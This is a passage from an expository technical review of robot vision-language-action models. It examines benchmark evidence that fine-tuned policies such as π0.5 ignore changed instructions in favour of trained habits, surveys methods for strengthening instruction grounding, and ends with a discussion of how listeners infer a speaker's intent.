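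On the suite with unseen objects, π0.5 touched the named object in 20.7% of episodes and the old one in 74.0%. It completed the named task in 6.9% and the old task in 69.6%. Unlike most published tests of unseen objects, this one gave the robot an instruction that conflicted with a behavior it had already learned.

The two tables also show that a policy can need an instruction without following it. π0 fell to 18.5% without an instruction, far below π0.5, but the two behaved almost alike when given counterfactual instructions. π0 may have failed simply because it had probably not seen an empty instruction in fine-tuning, whereas an ordinary sentence often triggered the usual task, whatever the sentence was about. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a similar pattern in simulation and on real robots. Changing the words affected how well the robots performed, so their networks were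 sensitive to language. But when the instruction named a different visible object, every policy tested mostly picked up the original one. Some of these policies were world-action models, a newer type of robot model that also predicts how the scene will change.

Some results differ greatly from the averages. On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of episodes and the old one in 37.1%. X-VLA completed 47.6% of the new long tasks and reverted to the old task in 9.1%, but it completed none of the new tasks in CF-Object. Fang and colleagues say the degree of failure depends on the model's architecture and training. Judging from their figures, it seems to depend just as much on the task.

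### Selection or recognition

A robot might go for the old object simply because it doesn't know which object the instruction names. The experiment described earlier, in which Fang and colleagues removed the old object and kept the instruction, counts against this as a general explanation. It used the CF-Spatial tasks, and the three models differed widely:

| Model | Touched the named object, old object present (%) | Old object removed (%) |
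|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 | 31.9 |
| π0 | 70.9 | 92.7 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 | 68.5 |
| Average | 39.0 | 64.4 |

Where removing the old object raises the success rate well above chance, the network could already connect the word with the object it names, since removing an object can't teach it a word. In the original scene, it selected the wrong object because the old one influenced the arm's movement more strongly than the word did.

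How far this holds depends on the model. If four objects remain on the table, a random reach hits the right one about a quarter of the time. OpenVLA-OFT's 31.9% is not far above that, so its improvement is weak evidence about what it recognises. The rates for π0 and π0.5 are much too high to be explained by chance. π0.5 also completed the named task in 54.4% of these episodes, up from 24.4%, so it had the motor skill for many of the tasks it had failed.

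LIBERO's spatial scenes weaken this comparison because they contain two identical bowls. If an instruction named the second bowl by its location, removing the first would also have made the second easier to identify, and some of the gain on such tasks would come from easier recognition.

The result also can't be applied directly to CF-OOD, where the robot may well have failed to recognise some of the objects. But a method that gives the instruction more weight when the robot chooses its movements, without teaching it any new objects, raised π0.5's grounding rate there from 20.7% to 36.4%. At least some of π0.5's failures on CF-OOD were therefore also failures of selection.

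### The same test on a real arm

Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real robot arm. In each scene, they recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each alternative, but none with unseen objects. They ran each instruction ten times and moved the objects between trials.

The same training produced a robot that followed instructions to take a different drink but mostly ignored instructions to take a cup in a different position. When the usual task was to pick up a Coke can, the robot went for the Sprite in all ten trials when told to, and for the Fanta in nine. In another task, with three identical white cups in a row, it had mostly practised taking the middle one. It took the middle cup in eight out of ten trials when told to take the left one, and in seven when told to take the right one.

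In another scene, the usual task was to pick up a cup, and the two alternatives were a Rubik's Cube and a toy basketball, neither of which had appeared in fine-tuning. π0.5 picked up the cube in five of the trials that asked for it, and the ball in six of the trials that asked for that. Fang and colleagues count four of the five failures with the cube as counterfactual failures, but their breakdown shows that the robot picked up the basketball in three of those four. Confusion between two unfamiliar objects seems a more likely explanation for those three than habit. When the instruction named the ball, however, the robot took the familiar cup three times.

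Habits could also determine when the robot stopped. It had practised putting an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to put only the apple there, it added the banana in eight trials out of ten. A tester who ended each trial as soon as the apple was on the tray would have recorded a success each time.

### LangGap

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) changed one part of the instruction at a time. They took 40 LIBERO tasks, wrote 59 more for the same starting scenes, and checked in the simulator that each new task was physically possible. They ran π0.5 on every task 20 times. It succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

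| What changed | Example | Tasks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object to move | bowl → ramekin | 38 | 29.3 |
| The destination | plate → stove | 13 | 0.0 |
| Which of two identical objects | bowl right of the ramekin → bowl right of the plate | 5 | 11.0 |
| The action | put the bowl somewhere → open a drawer | 3 | 31.7 |

π0.5 failed in all 260 episodes when the destination changed. When the object changed, its success rate ranged from 0 to 80% across tasks. In the spatial suite, where the robot had always moved a bowl, it succeeded in only 3 of 160 episodes when told to move a ramekin or a cookie box. In LIBERO-Object, which uses a variety of groceries, it succeeded in 166 of 440. Hou and Zhao suspect that it succeeded where the new instruction resembled something from training.

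LangGap has a useful property that standard LIBERO lacks, which is a ceiling on what a robot can score without using the words. Suppose a scene has $k$ possible tasks, and a robot that ignores language completes task $j$ with probability $p_j$, whatever the instruction. If it completes at most one task per episode, these probabilities add up to no more than 1. A tester who asks for each task equally often will then find an average success rate of

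$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\;\le\;\frac{1}{k}$$

With four tasks in a scene, the robot can't get above 25%, however skilled it is. (A robot that did all the tasks one after another would get round this limit, because the simulator ends the episode at the first success, but nothing in LIBERO's demonstrations teaches that.)

The same reasoning gives a ceiling for a whole suite, namely the number of layouts divided by the number of tasks. Counting one layout for each original task in the spatial and object suites, and a single layout for LIBERO-Goal, one can compare the ceiling with π0.5's results on original and changed tasks together:

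| Suite | Layouts | Tasks, original and changed | Ceiling without language (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 10 | 38 | 26 | 30 |
| Object | 10 | 32 | 31 | 57 |
| Goal | 1 | 19 | 5 | 65 |

Hou and Zhao conclude that current VLAs largely ignore instructions. This fairly describes π0.5 in the spatial suite, where a skilled robot with no access to the instructions could have done nearly as well, but it is too strong for the other two suites. In LIBERO-Goal, the network needed the instructions to learn the tasks at all, and they also influenced its later behavior more than in the other suites.

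Hou and Zhao also tested π0, π0-FAST and SmolVLA, which completed between 2.7% and 8.6% of the changed tasks. But these models completed only 38 to 48% of the original tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of their failure on the changed tasks was due to language and how much to poor skill. Fang and colleagues' version of π0 had completed 94.2% of the standard tasks, so the two teams evidently tested copies of π0 that were not equally well trained.

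### Rewording the task and replacing it

Two other benchmarks, both from October 2025, compare rewording an instruction with changing the task. Rewording "pick up the bottle" as "grab the bottle" leaves the correct movements the same, while changing the task requires different movements.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 episodes per task. With reworded instructions, the models averaged between 82% and 98% success on each suite, about the same as with the original wording. With changed tasks, no model succeeded in more than 4% of episodes on any task.

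Zhou and colleagues illustrate why following a reworded instruction doesn't show that a robot understands language. A robot that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket also did so when told to "grab" the dressing and "set" it in the basket, but it did the same when the instruction was "xxx". When they put a can of alphabet soup where the dressing had been and left the instruction unchanged, the arm went through the same movements with the soup.

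Their changed tasks are a less clean test than LIBERO-CF because some used new sets of objects as well as new instructions. Those scenes differed somewhat from the training scenes, which may partly explain the near-zero scores.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, including camera angle, lighting and wording. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. They considered three explanations for this relatively small drop. The models might be good at language, they might pick out a few keywords, or they might make little use of the instruction at all. OpenVLA-OFT still did well on rewordings that replaced the keywords with common-sense descriptions, which counts against the keyword explanation.

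To decide between the other two explanations, they first removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's performance on LIBERO-Object hardly changed. They then changed the target named in the instruction, so that "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry on with the original item. Both results favour the third explanation for OpenVLA-OFT.

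That explanation doesn't fit every model they tested. Rewording the instructions cut the original OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 26.8%. A model that ignored its instructions could not lose about 50 points when only the words changed, so OpenVLA evidently depended on the exact wording it had been trained with. The two teams that tried blank instructions also disagree about which tasks suffer. Fei and colleagues write that OpenVLA-OFT did significantly worse only on the long tasks, whereas Fang and colleagues found a modest loss there and a collapse on LIBERO-Goal. The second pattern is easier to understand, since the ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal start from the same scene.

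Rewording tests are still common, and a developer who reports only those can make a robot look much more attentive to instructions than it is. *CounterAlign* (2026) compares its new training method with plain imitation on LIBERO-PRO. The two did about equally well when the wording or the objects' appearance changed, and the new method did better mainly when objects had moved or the task was different.

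### How much narrow training explains

All of these models were fine-tuned on LIBERO demonstrations, most of which come from layouts with a single instruction, so the results don't show how π0.5 would behave straight after pretraining. Perhaps any network would form habits on such data, and a model with broader experience might not. But Fang and colleagues point out that users fine-tune VLAs on small sets of tasks because they expect the pretrained abilities to survive. If a few hundred recordings are enough to make a robot disregard a noun it understands, a developer needs to know that before deploying it.

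Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, raise a related objection. The altered scenes and instructions in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus fall outside the training distribution, so a drop in success might only reflect weak generalization. To avoid this problem, they used a block-stacking task from SimplerEnv whose standard instruction is to put the green block on the yellow one, and reversed the instruction. They had checked that the training data contained the reversed version about as often as the standard one.

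Two of the four models tested, CogACT-Base and InternVLA-M1, lost more performance from this reversal than from any other change in the experiment, and unfamiliarity can't explain that. The two models with the highest standard scores, X-VLA-WidowX and Dexbotic, maintained their performance, which shows that a VLA can follow the instruction when its training has included both options.

Recording several tasks in each scene makes training data less narrow, but it did not make VLAs reliable on unseen objects in *LIBERO-X*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,520 new demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes, an average of six tasks per scene compared with 2.6 in the original LIBERO. They fine-tuned five VLAs on this data and tested them at five levels of difficulty. π0.5 did best at every level. It succeeded in 65.2% of trials when the objects had moved only slightly, and in 24.1% at the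 fourth level, which adds objects with new looks and new identities. Within that level, it succeeded in 28.9% of trials in scenes with confusingly similar objects and 7.2% of trials with unseen objects.

So giving each scene a more varied set of instructions was not enough to produce a robot that reliably carried out new ones. It is less clear that the robot failed because it ignored the words. The levels are cumulative, so a robot at the fourth level also has to cope with objects in new places and new arrangements. There were only about four demonstrations of each task. Wang and colleagues also scored completed tasks, not the choice of object, so a fumbled grasp of the right object counted as a failure.

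### Movements the robot has not practised

The same difficulty affects the most striking number in LangGap. When the instruction is to move the bowl to the stove instead of the plate, the robot has to carry it along a path it never took in that scene. It might have moved toward the stove in many of the 260 episodes without reaching it. Hou and Zhao write that the model never redirected its movement to another location, but they report only success rates, which don't measure where the arm was going.

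In one scene from Fang and colleagues' real-robot trials, π0.5 had 20 demonstrations of stacking one cup on another, one of putting the cup on a plate, and one of putting it in a basket. The robot headed for the plate in seven of ten trials when told to use the plate, and for the basket in all ten when told to use the basket, but it completed each task only twice. It mostly followed the instruction but lacked the skill to finish, so its success rate alone would wrongly suggest that it mostly ignored the destination.

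Lack of practice is unlikely to fully explain LangGap's score of zero, however. LIBERO-Goal includes putting a bowl on a stove and on top of a cabinet, and the π0.5 that Hou and Zhao tested succeeded in 97% of the original episodes in that suite. It had therefore made similar movements many times in a different layout. If it were regularly heading for the stove, it should reach it occasionally. The failures on changed destinations probably reflect both a strong habit and a harder movement, but the published data can't separate the two.

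The motor explanation is much weaker when the instruction names a different object. Picking up the wrong object takes as much skill as picking up the right one of similar shape, and the grounding rate requires only that the gripper touch the object. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT never lifted the newly named object and lifted the old one in 94.0% of episodes. Given an empty instruction, it lifted the same object first in 96.0% of the paired runs. The team also helped several models with the movement by guiding the arm's approach to the object and then the carrying. This raised success without changing the networks, so motor skill was part of the problem in their altered scenes, but they concluded that a robot also needs explicit help finding the right target.

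### Following the words to a remembered place

A robot can also respond to the instruction without looking for the object it names. If the tomato sauce always stood in the same spot on the table during training, the robot may have learned to associate the words "tomato sauce" with that spot instead of the object.

Allada, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training* that knowing which LIBERO-Object task is running is enough to know where to reach. Each of the ten tasks comes with 50 stored starting states. The task files allow the target to start anywhere in a 5 by 5 cm square, but in six tasks its position is the same in every stored state, and in the other four its positions span less than 2 cm. Across the ten tasks, the targets occupy only two places, 22.1 cm apart, with five targets at each.

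To see whether this matters, they wrote a controller that received the task number but no camera image or instruction. It looked up the target's average position and reached for it. On the alphabet soup task, it succeeded in 25 of 30 trials. When they placed the soup at random within the square that the task file specifies, it succeeded in only 10 of 30. When they gave it the soup's true position, it succeeded in all 30, so the new positions were not too hard to reach.

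The experiment covers one task and a hand-written controller. Allada and colleagues state that they have not shown any trained policy using this regularity. Their result shows that a robot could score well on this task without finding the soup, but only other experiments can show what VLAs do.

Jiang and colleagues trained a small network that received images and, in place of the instruction, an arbitrary code for each task. It scored 99.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, 100% on LIBERO-Object, 98.8% on LIBERO-Goal and 92.4% on LIBERO-Long. A robot does need the instruction in LIBERO-Goal, but only to tell ten fixed sentences apart, so a high score there is no evidence that it has connected the word "bowl" with the object.

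Other evidence suggests that trained VLAs rely on position. For several of the models that Fei and colleagues tested, adding distracting objects had little effect on performance, but moving the target reduced it sharply. Zhou and colleagues moved objects by increasing distances and found that the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator units. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at displacements up to 0.4.

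*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examines where the arm goes when it misses. When the instruction changed, OpenVLA-OFT and two other VLAs still went to the location for the scene's original task, as the visual shortcut predicts. π0 and π0.5 followed the new instruction, but went to where the named object had been in training, even if it was now somewhere else. The paper calls this an instruction shortcut. It fits a rival goal, "go to the named object's usual place".

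A test that changes only the instruction can fail to reveal that a robot learned to go to remembered places. If every object is where it was in training, the robot will still find the right one and pass. *Spa-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, makes the same criticism of tests with a fixed scene.

The two places in LIBERO-Object can also produce the opposite error, in which a tester wrongly concludes that the robot ignored the instruction. This can happen when the tester keeps the layout for one of the ten targets but asks for another. In training, four of the other nine targets stood exactly where the first target now stands. A robot asked for one of those four may go to the place it remembers for that object and pick up the first target instead. Some failures on changed LIBERO-Object tasks may be of this kind, including some in LIBERO-CF and LIBERO-Plus. This explanation doesn't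 apply to most of CF-Spatial, because its targets had only been background objects and no demonstration had associated their names with a place to reach for.

Memorized positions don't explain all of the π models' behavior, because π0.5, unlike π0, sometimes reached the named object after it had been moved.

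## Whether broader training makes robots follow instructions against habit

The VLAs that kept repeating old tasks in LIBERO-CF and LangGap had all finished their training on a small set of simulated scenes. A robot with broader training may behave differently, and the best evidence of this comes from π0.7, which Ai and colleagues tested on real robots without fine-tuning for the tasks. Other researchers have tried to improve narrowly trained robots by giving the instruction more weight, changing the training procedure, or recording more tasks in each scene. Most of these methods help, but some may only replace one rival goal with another.

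### Two reversed household tasks

Ai and colleagues tested the robot on the reverse of two tasks that they had recorded in only one direction. In the first task, demonstrators cleared a table by putting trash in a trash bin and dishes in a dish bin. In the test, "Reverse Bussing", the robot has to put the trash in the dish bin and the dishes in the trash bin. In the second task, demonstrators moved food from a fridge to a microwave. In "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", the robot has to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge.

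Ai and colleagues plot the robot's average progress on each task without giving the values, so only the direction of the results is clear. π0.7 did significantly better than its predecessors π0.5 and π0.6 on both tasks, although on the second it needed generated pictures of what to achieve.

Reverse Bussing is a good test of whether the robot can overcome a habit. The robot earns one point for each of seven dishes and utensils it puts in the trash, and one for each of five pieces of trash it puts in the dish bin. A robot that sorted everything the usual way would score zero. One that threw everything in the trash would score 7 out of 12, or 58%. A middling score would therefore show that the habit had weakened, but not that the robot was sorting as instructed.

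The score on the fridge task is harder to interpret because four of its six points are for opening and closing the two doors, which the usual task also involves. A robot could therefore reach 67% without moving the plate. In some runs, a person coached π0.7 through this task step by step. Ai and colleagues then trained a planning model on the coaching, and the robot did about as well when that model supplied the steps. Either way, the VLA had to carry out only the current step, while the person or the planning model kept track of where the food should end up. These runs show that short instructions can override a habit, but they are weaker evidence that the VLA itself pursued an outcome over the whole task.

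### From words to pictures

A separate network generates the pictures from the current camera images and the current step, such as putting the plate in the fridge. The pictures show how the scene should look once the step is complete. π0.7 receives them along with the instruction and chooses its movements. The control program requests new pictures when the step changes, or after four seconds.

Ai and colleagues built the picture generator from BAGEL, an image model with 14 billion parameters already trained on web data. They trained it further on robot recordings, first-person videos of people, and public collections of videos and edited images. A generator with this training can draw a plate in a fridge even if no robot in the recordings moved one there from a microwave.

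The target pictures also give the VLA a simpler problem. It mostly has to work out which movement leads from the current scene to the pictured one. The scene may still suggest the usual task, but the picture shows a different result.

On the fridge task, the pictures made a critical difference, so the words alone had too little influence on the VLA's movements. With the pictures, a different network interpreted the words and the VLA followed its output. The system as a whole still succeeded. The pictures also make errors easier to trace, because an observer can check whether the picture shows the plate in the fridge or the microwave. If the picture is right and the arm does something else, the error is in how the VLA acts on the picture.

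### Unusual descriptions

Ai and colleagues also gave π0.7 instructions that describe an object without naming it. They asked for two objects on an office desk: the one a person would use to eat soup, and the fruit on the largest plate. All the models did well with simple instructions such as "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did significantly better than the older models on the unusual descriptions, and better still when it was also given generated pictures.

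These instructions rule out some rival goals that ordinary object names do not. In INT-ACT, robots often moved the wrong object when the scene contained both a toy rabbit and the "rabbit's favorite vegetable". A robot that reaches for any object the instruction mentions could likewise take the plate when asked for "the fruit on the largest plate". To get it right consistently, a robot has to compare the plates and then find the fruit. But the test does not require the robot to overcome a habit, because nothing in the recordings linked that desk to a different task.

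In a broader test, Ai and colleagues took the robot to four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They gave it 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying items away or cleaning up a spill. The rooms were messy and offered many possible tasks, so the robot needed the instructions to choose among them. π0.7 followed a larger share of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6.

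### How far two reversals can be generalised

The reversed tasks show that an instruction can override a trained habit in a VLA, at least when a picture generator helps interpret the instruction. This is evidence against the view that VLAs inevitably learn to do the usual task for each scene. But π0.7's developers chose only two cases, so the results don't show how often it would overcome such habits. They also report the robot's progress but not what it did when it failed, so the score could fall equally whether the robot dropped a plate or returned to its old routine.

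It is also unclear which part of π0.7's training caused the improvement. Compared with π0.6, it had more varied data, longer prompts and labels for the quality of each recording. Ai and colleagues found that on some new short tasks, removing the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance much more than removing a random 20%, but they didn't repeat this comparison on the reversed tasks. Varied training is a plausible explanation, especially since web data and recordings from more homes had already helped π0.5 choose the right object, but nobody has isolated its effect on habits.

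The developers of such a large model can't easily establish that its data contain only one direction of a task. Ai and colleagues, for example, had not collected any demonstrations of loading an air fryer, but π0.7 made a partial attempt when they simply told it to load a sweet potato into one. They then searched the data for an explanation and eventually found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related recordings in a public dataset. The reversed fridge task probably has familiar parts too, since the example training labels they show include an instruction to put ketchup in the fridge. But even if a few recordings showed food going back into the fridge, the robot would still have had to act against the much more common pattern.

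The results for π0.7 are compatible with the failures in LIBERO-CF because the models that failed had been narrowly fine-tuned and π0.7 had not. Fine-tuning π0.7 on a few hundred recordings of one job might create a habit that its broad training does not overcome. Nobody has published a test of π0.7 after such fine-tuning.

### Amplifying the effect of the words

Fang and colleagues, who built LIBERO-CF, devised a method called Counterfactual Action Guidance to counter a habit after fine-tuning. At each step, the control program obtains two predictions from the same camera images. One uses the instruction ($a_{\text{cond}}$) and the other does not ($a_{\text{uncond}}$). The program then combines them:

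$$a_{\text{CAG}}=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}})$$

The difference in brackets is the instruction's effect on the movement, and $\omega$ scales that effect. With $\omega=0$ the robot ignores the instruction, and with $\omega=1$ it behaves as it normally would.

Suppose the alphabet soup is on the left and the tomato sauce is on the right. Without an instruction, the network would move the gripper 10 mm to the left. When told to fetch the sauce, it moves the gripper 4 mm to the left. The instruction shifts the movement 6 mm to the right, which is too little to change its direction. Multiplying that shift by $\omega=1.5$ moves the gripper 1 mm to the left, and multiplying it by $\omega=3$ moves the gripper 8 mm to the right. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. Larger values weakened the habit further but eventually made the robot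 clumsier.

They tested two versions. One runs the same VLA with and without the instruction. The other takes the second prediction from a separate network trained without instructions. The averages over LIBERO-CF's four suites, in per cent of episodes, were:

| Model | Guidance | Touched the named object | Completed the named task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
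| | Same network | 5.8 | 0.9 | 76.3 |
| | Separate network | 11.3 | 2.1 | 41.0 |
| π0 | None | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| | Same network | 31.9 | 9.6 | 27.6 |
| | Separate network | 37.3 | 10.4 | 25.8 |
| π0.5 | None | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| | Same network | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| | Separate network | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

Guidance reduced the old behaviour much more than it increased the new one. With the separate network, π0.5's completion rate fell by 24.7 points on the old task and rose by only 8.5 points on the named task. The model still completed the old task more often than the named one. For OpenVLA-OFT, the rate fell by 37.6 points on the old task and rose by 1.7 points on the named task.

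The method worked better on the real arm, where guidance from a separate network raised the grounding rate by 9.4 points on average and the success rate by 17.2. In the scene where the robot had to stack a cup, put it on a plate or put it in a basket, success rose by 36.7 points.

Counterfactual Action Guidance leaves the VLA's weights unchanged, so it can't give the robot a goal it didn't already have some tendency to pursue. If the instruction makes no difference to the predicted movement, amplifying that difference does nothing. The method also amplifies whatever effect the words have, even if it is the opposite of what they ask for. OpenVLA usually carried out a task even when the instruction forbade it, so "do not put the bowl on the stove" evidently moved it towards the stove, and guidance would probably strengthen that effect.

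### Recording the alternatives

A developer can also weaken a habit by recording more than one task in each scene. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of the usual task in a scene and zero, one or two demonstrations of each of two alternative tasks. They ran four of the alternative tasks ten times each. The table totals their results. Its second column gives the maximum that ignoring the instruction could add to the training loss, calculated as before.

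| Demonstrations of each alternative | Limit, in bits | Successes out of 40 | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 22 | 30 |

Two demonstrations of each alternative helped more than guidance alone, and combining the two worked best. But the demonstrations both made the instruction useful to the network and showed it how to reach the left-hand cup or the basket. Success rates don't show how much each effect contributed.

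Hou and Zhao added demonstrations of LangGap's changed tasks to the training data, with much less success. Training on one changed task raised the success rate on that task to 90%. But the success rate on the changed tasks was only 28% when they trained on five changed tasks and one original task, and 4% when they mixed the new demonstrations with those for all 40 original tasks.

The 90% is not good evidence of instruction following, because a robot that learns one changed task can replace its old habit with a new one. The 28% and the 4% are more informative, because the robot had several tasks to tell apart. It failed most of the time even on tasks it had trained on, so adding instructions to the data doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to use them. The two experiments used different robots and different mixtures of tasks, so we can't tell from them how many demonstrations a developer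 would need.

Lian and colleagues also recommend collecting scenes in which several tasks are possible, which they call the fundamental long-term solution. But they say that re-recording existing datasets would be expensive and that a network may still find shortcuts in broader data, so they also changed the training objective.

### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

Lian and colleagues developed their method, LangForce, after finding that a model trained without instructions did almost as well on RoboCasa as the normal one. The idea is to reward the network for actions from which one could guess the instruction:

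$$\log \pi(a\mid v,\ell)-\log p(a\mid v)=\log\frac{p(\ell\mid a,v)}{p(\ell\mid v)}$$

Here $a$ is the action, $v$ the camera image and $\ell$ the instruction. The right-hand side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction from the image and action together than from the image alone. If a kitchen has a drawer and a stove, an arm moving towards the drawer makes "open the drawer" much more likely. But if the data pair that kitchen only with that instruction, the image alone identifies it, so the fraction equals 1, its logarithm is zero and there is nothing to reward. LangForce therefore depends on some variety in the data.

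In practice, the network summarises the information needed for the movement in 64 special tokens. During training, it runs once with these tokens before the instruction, where they have access only to the image, and once with them after the instruction. In the image-only run, the network predicts the instruction from the image and the tokens to estimate the formula's numerator. But tokens computed from the image alone can't contain information about the instruction that the image lacks, so the formula doesn't fully explain why the method works.

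The method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. In SimplerEnv, adding the 64 tokens without the new objective raised success to only 57.5%, so most of the gain there came from the rest of the method. Both benchmarks test whether a robot completes standard tasks, and a robot can improve on them without becoming better at following a changed instruction.

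Lian and colleagues' real-robot test with vegetables depends more on the instruction. They recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene, so the instruction determined which one to pick up. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, and the same model with ordinary training succeeded in 71. In a separate test with a block of an unseen colour, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, the ordinarily trained model in 2 and π0.5 in 7.

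### Learning to move before learning to follow instructions

In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu and colleagues propose training in two stages, and call the resulting system BayesVLA. The first stage uses only images and movements, and teaches the robot what it could do in a scene. The second adds the instruction, which teaches it to choose among those possibilities:

$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell)\propto \pi^{p}(a\mid v)\,L(\ell\mid v,a)$$

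With a mango, an apple and a sponge on the table, the first factor, $\pi^p$, favours any workable grasp on any of the three, while the second, $L$, favours grasps on the object named in the instruction. The team didn't have to train $\pi^p$ for picking things up, because an existing model, AnyGrasp, already proposes grasps for whatever is in view.

They argue that this order discourages the visual shortcut. In the first stage, the network learns what it can from the images, and BayesVLA then freezes that part. The second stage can reduce the training loss further only by using the words.

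The argument holds only if the camera image doesn't already reveal the instruction. Xu and colleagues checked this by training a classifier to guess the instruction from a single camera frame. The remaining uncertainty was about 0.000000002, practically zero, for LIBERO's object tasks and 0.072, still small, for their own simulated pick-and-place dataset. When LIBERO-PRO changed the task in the object suite, BayesVLA succeeded in 10% of episodes and π0.5 in 1%. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score to the lack of varied instructions in the training data.

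On Xu and colleagues' own dataset, their model BayesVLA succeeded in 84% of trials with familiar objects and 56% with unseen ones, compared with 48% and 38% for π0.5. Much of the gap on familiar objects reflects motor skill, because π0.5 usually understood those instructions and then misjudged the grasp. The gap also depends on how well π0.5 was trained. Their later paper, *APT*, reports 84% and 70% for π0.5 on what appears to be the same benchmark, which would put π0.5 ahead of BayesVLA on unseen objects.

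APT keeps the two stages but applies them to the part of a VLA that generates movements, which normally starts from random weights. It first trains this part on images and movements from half of the robot data, then adds layers that take in the instruction and trains the whole network.

Adding the first stage raised the model's success rate in simulated trials from 88% to 98% with familiar objects and from 56% to 84% with unseen ones. On a real robot, APT succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with unseen objects and π0.5 in 11.

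In another real-robot experiment, APT and π0.5 each had to do two jobs in a row. When a person gave separate instructions for each job, both models did well, even when the team changed the verbs and nouns or swapped objects between the jobs. So π0.5 can follow changed instructions after fine-tuning in some settings. When one long instruction described both jobs, APT still did well, but π0.5 nearly always failed. It tended to put every object in the storage box, including those meant for the second job.

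### When the named object has moved

Xu and colleagues also compared APT, LangForce and π0.5 on two kinds of change from LIBERO-PRO. One changes the object named in the instruction. The other keeps the instruction and swaps the positions of the objects. The table averages their results over four suites, in per cent:

| Model | Instruction changed | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1 | 21 |
| LangForce | 21 | 7 |
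| APT, vision-language model shielded from the movement training | 18 | 20 |
| APT, all parts trained together | 28 | 27 |

LangForce did far better than π0.5 when the instruction changed and far worse when the objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that it relies too heavily on the words and no longer uses the image well enough to adapt to a new layout. The results would also fit the rival goal "go to the named object's usual place", which causes errors only when the object moves. If LangForce learned this goal, the method replaced a habit tied to the scene with one tied to the words.

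APT's balanced scores are better evidence that it uses the words to find the object. Even its stronger version failed in more than 70% of episodes, though these may not all be failures to follow instructions. The comparison also included CaP-X, in which a language model writes a program that calls learned robot skills. It succeeded in only 14 to 18% of episodes with changed instructions in the three suites where the team reports results. Since a language model should have little trouble interpreting such simple requests, much of the difficulty probably lies in perception or movement.

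APT, BayesVLA and LangForce all learn from recordings in which the demonstrator performed the labeled task. Such recordings can teach a robot to choose its task based on the instruction, but they fit the goal "carry out the task the words describe" just as well as "bring about what the speaker wants". π0.7's reversed table-clearing has the same ambiguity. The testers wanted the plates in the trash, so a robot pursuing either goal would have thrown them away.

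## Following the words and doing what the speaker meant

The literal content of an instruction is what its words require in the scene where someone says them. The speaker's intention is the outcome the speaker wanted by saying them. If someone says "clear the table" while a guest is still drinking coffee, the instruction literally requires removing the guest's cup, but the speaker almost certainly wants the cup to stay.

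Let $W(\ell,s)$ be the set of outcomes that satisfy the words of instruction $\ell$ in scene $s$, and let $G(\ell,s)$ be, as before, the set that the speaker would accept. Robot recordings fit both the intended goal and the rival goal of satisfying the words, because their labels rarely name a missing object and the demonstrators rarely stop to ask a question.

### How listeners infer an intention

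Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975) gives the classic account of how people infer a speaker's intentions from their words. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. If the literal content of a remark would be unhelpful alone, they look for something the speaker could have meant that would make it helpful. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says they have run out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open or sells petrol, but the driver infers both because the answer would be pointless otherwise.

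Frank and Goodman turned this reasoning into a probability model in 2012. The listener considers what the speaker might want, $t$, and asks how likely a speaker who wanted $t$ would be to choose the words $u$:

$$P(t\mid u)\propto P(u\mid t)\,P(t)$$

Suppose there are two cups on a table, one with a lid, and someone asks for "the cup". A speaker who wanted the lidded cup could have said "the cup with the lid", which always gets the right cup, whereas "the cup" gets it half the time. If speakers choose phrases in proportion to how often they get the right cup, a speaker who wanted the lidded cup would say "the cup" with probability 1/3. A speaker who wanted the plain cup has no better short phrase and says "the cup" every time. If both cups were equally likely beforehand, there is now a 75% chance that the speaker wants the plain one. If the speaker is about to drive off, which makes the lidded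 cup 80% likely beforehand, the lidded cup is still the better guess, at 57%.

Later work on following instructions also uses the speaker's actions as evidence of what they meant. If someone puts out four plates and asks for the forks, they probably want four forks. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an assistant that models the speaker as carrying out a plan and infers the goal from both words and actions. In two simulated settings, it was more accurate and more helpful than a language model that followed instructions literally.

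### "Bring me a drink"

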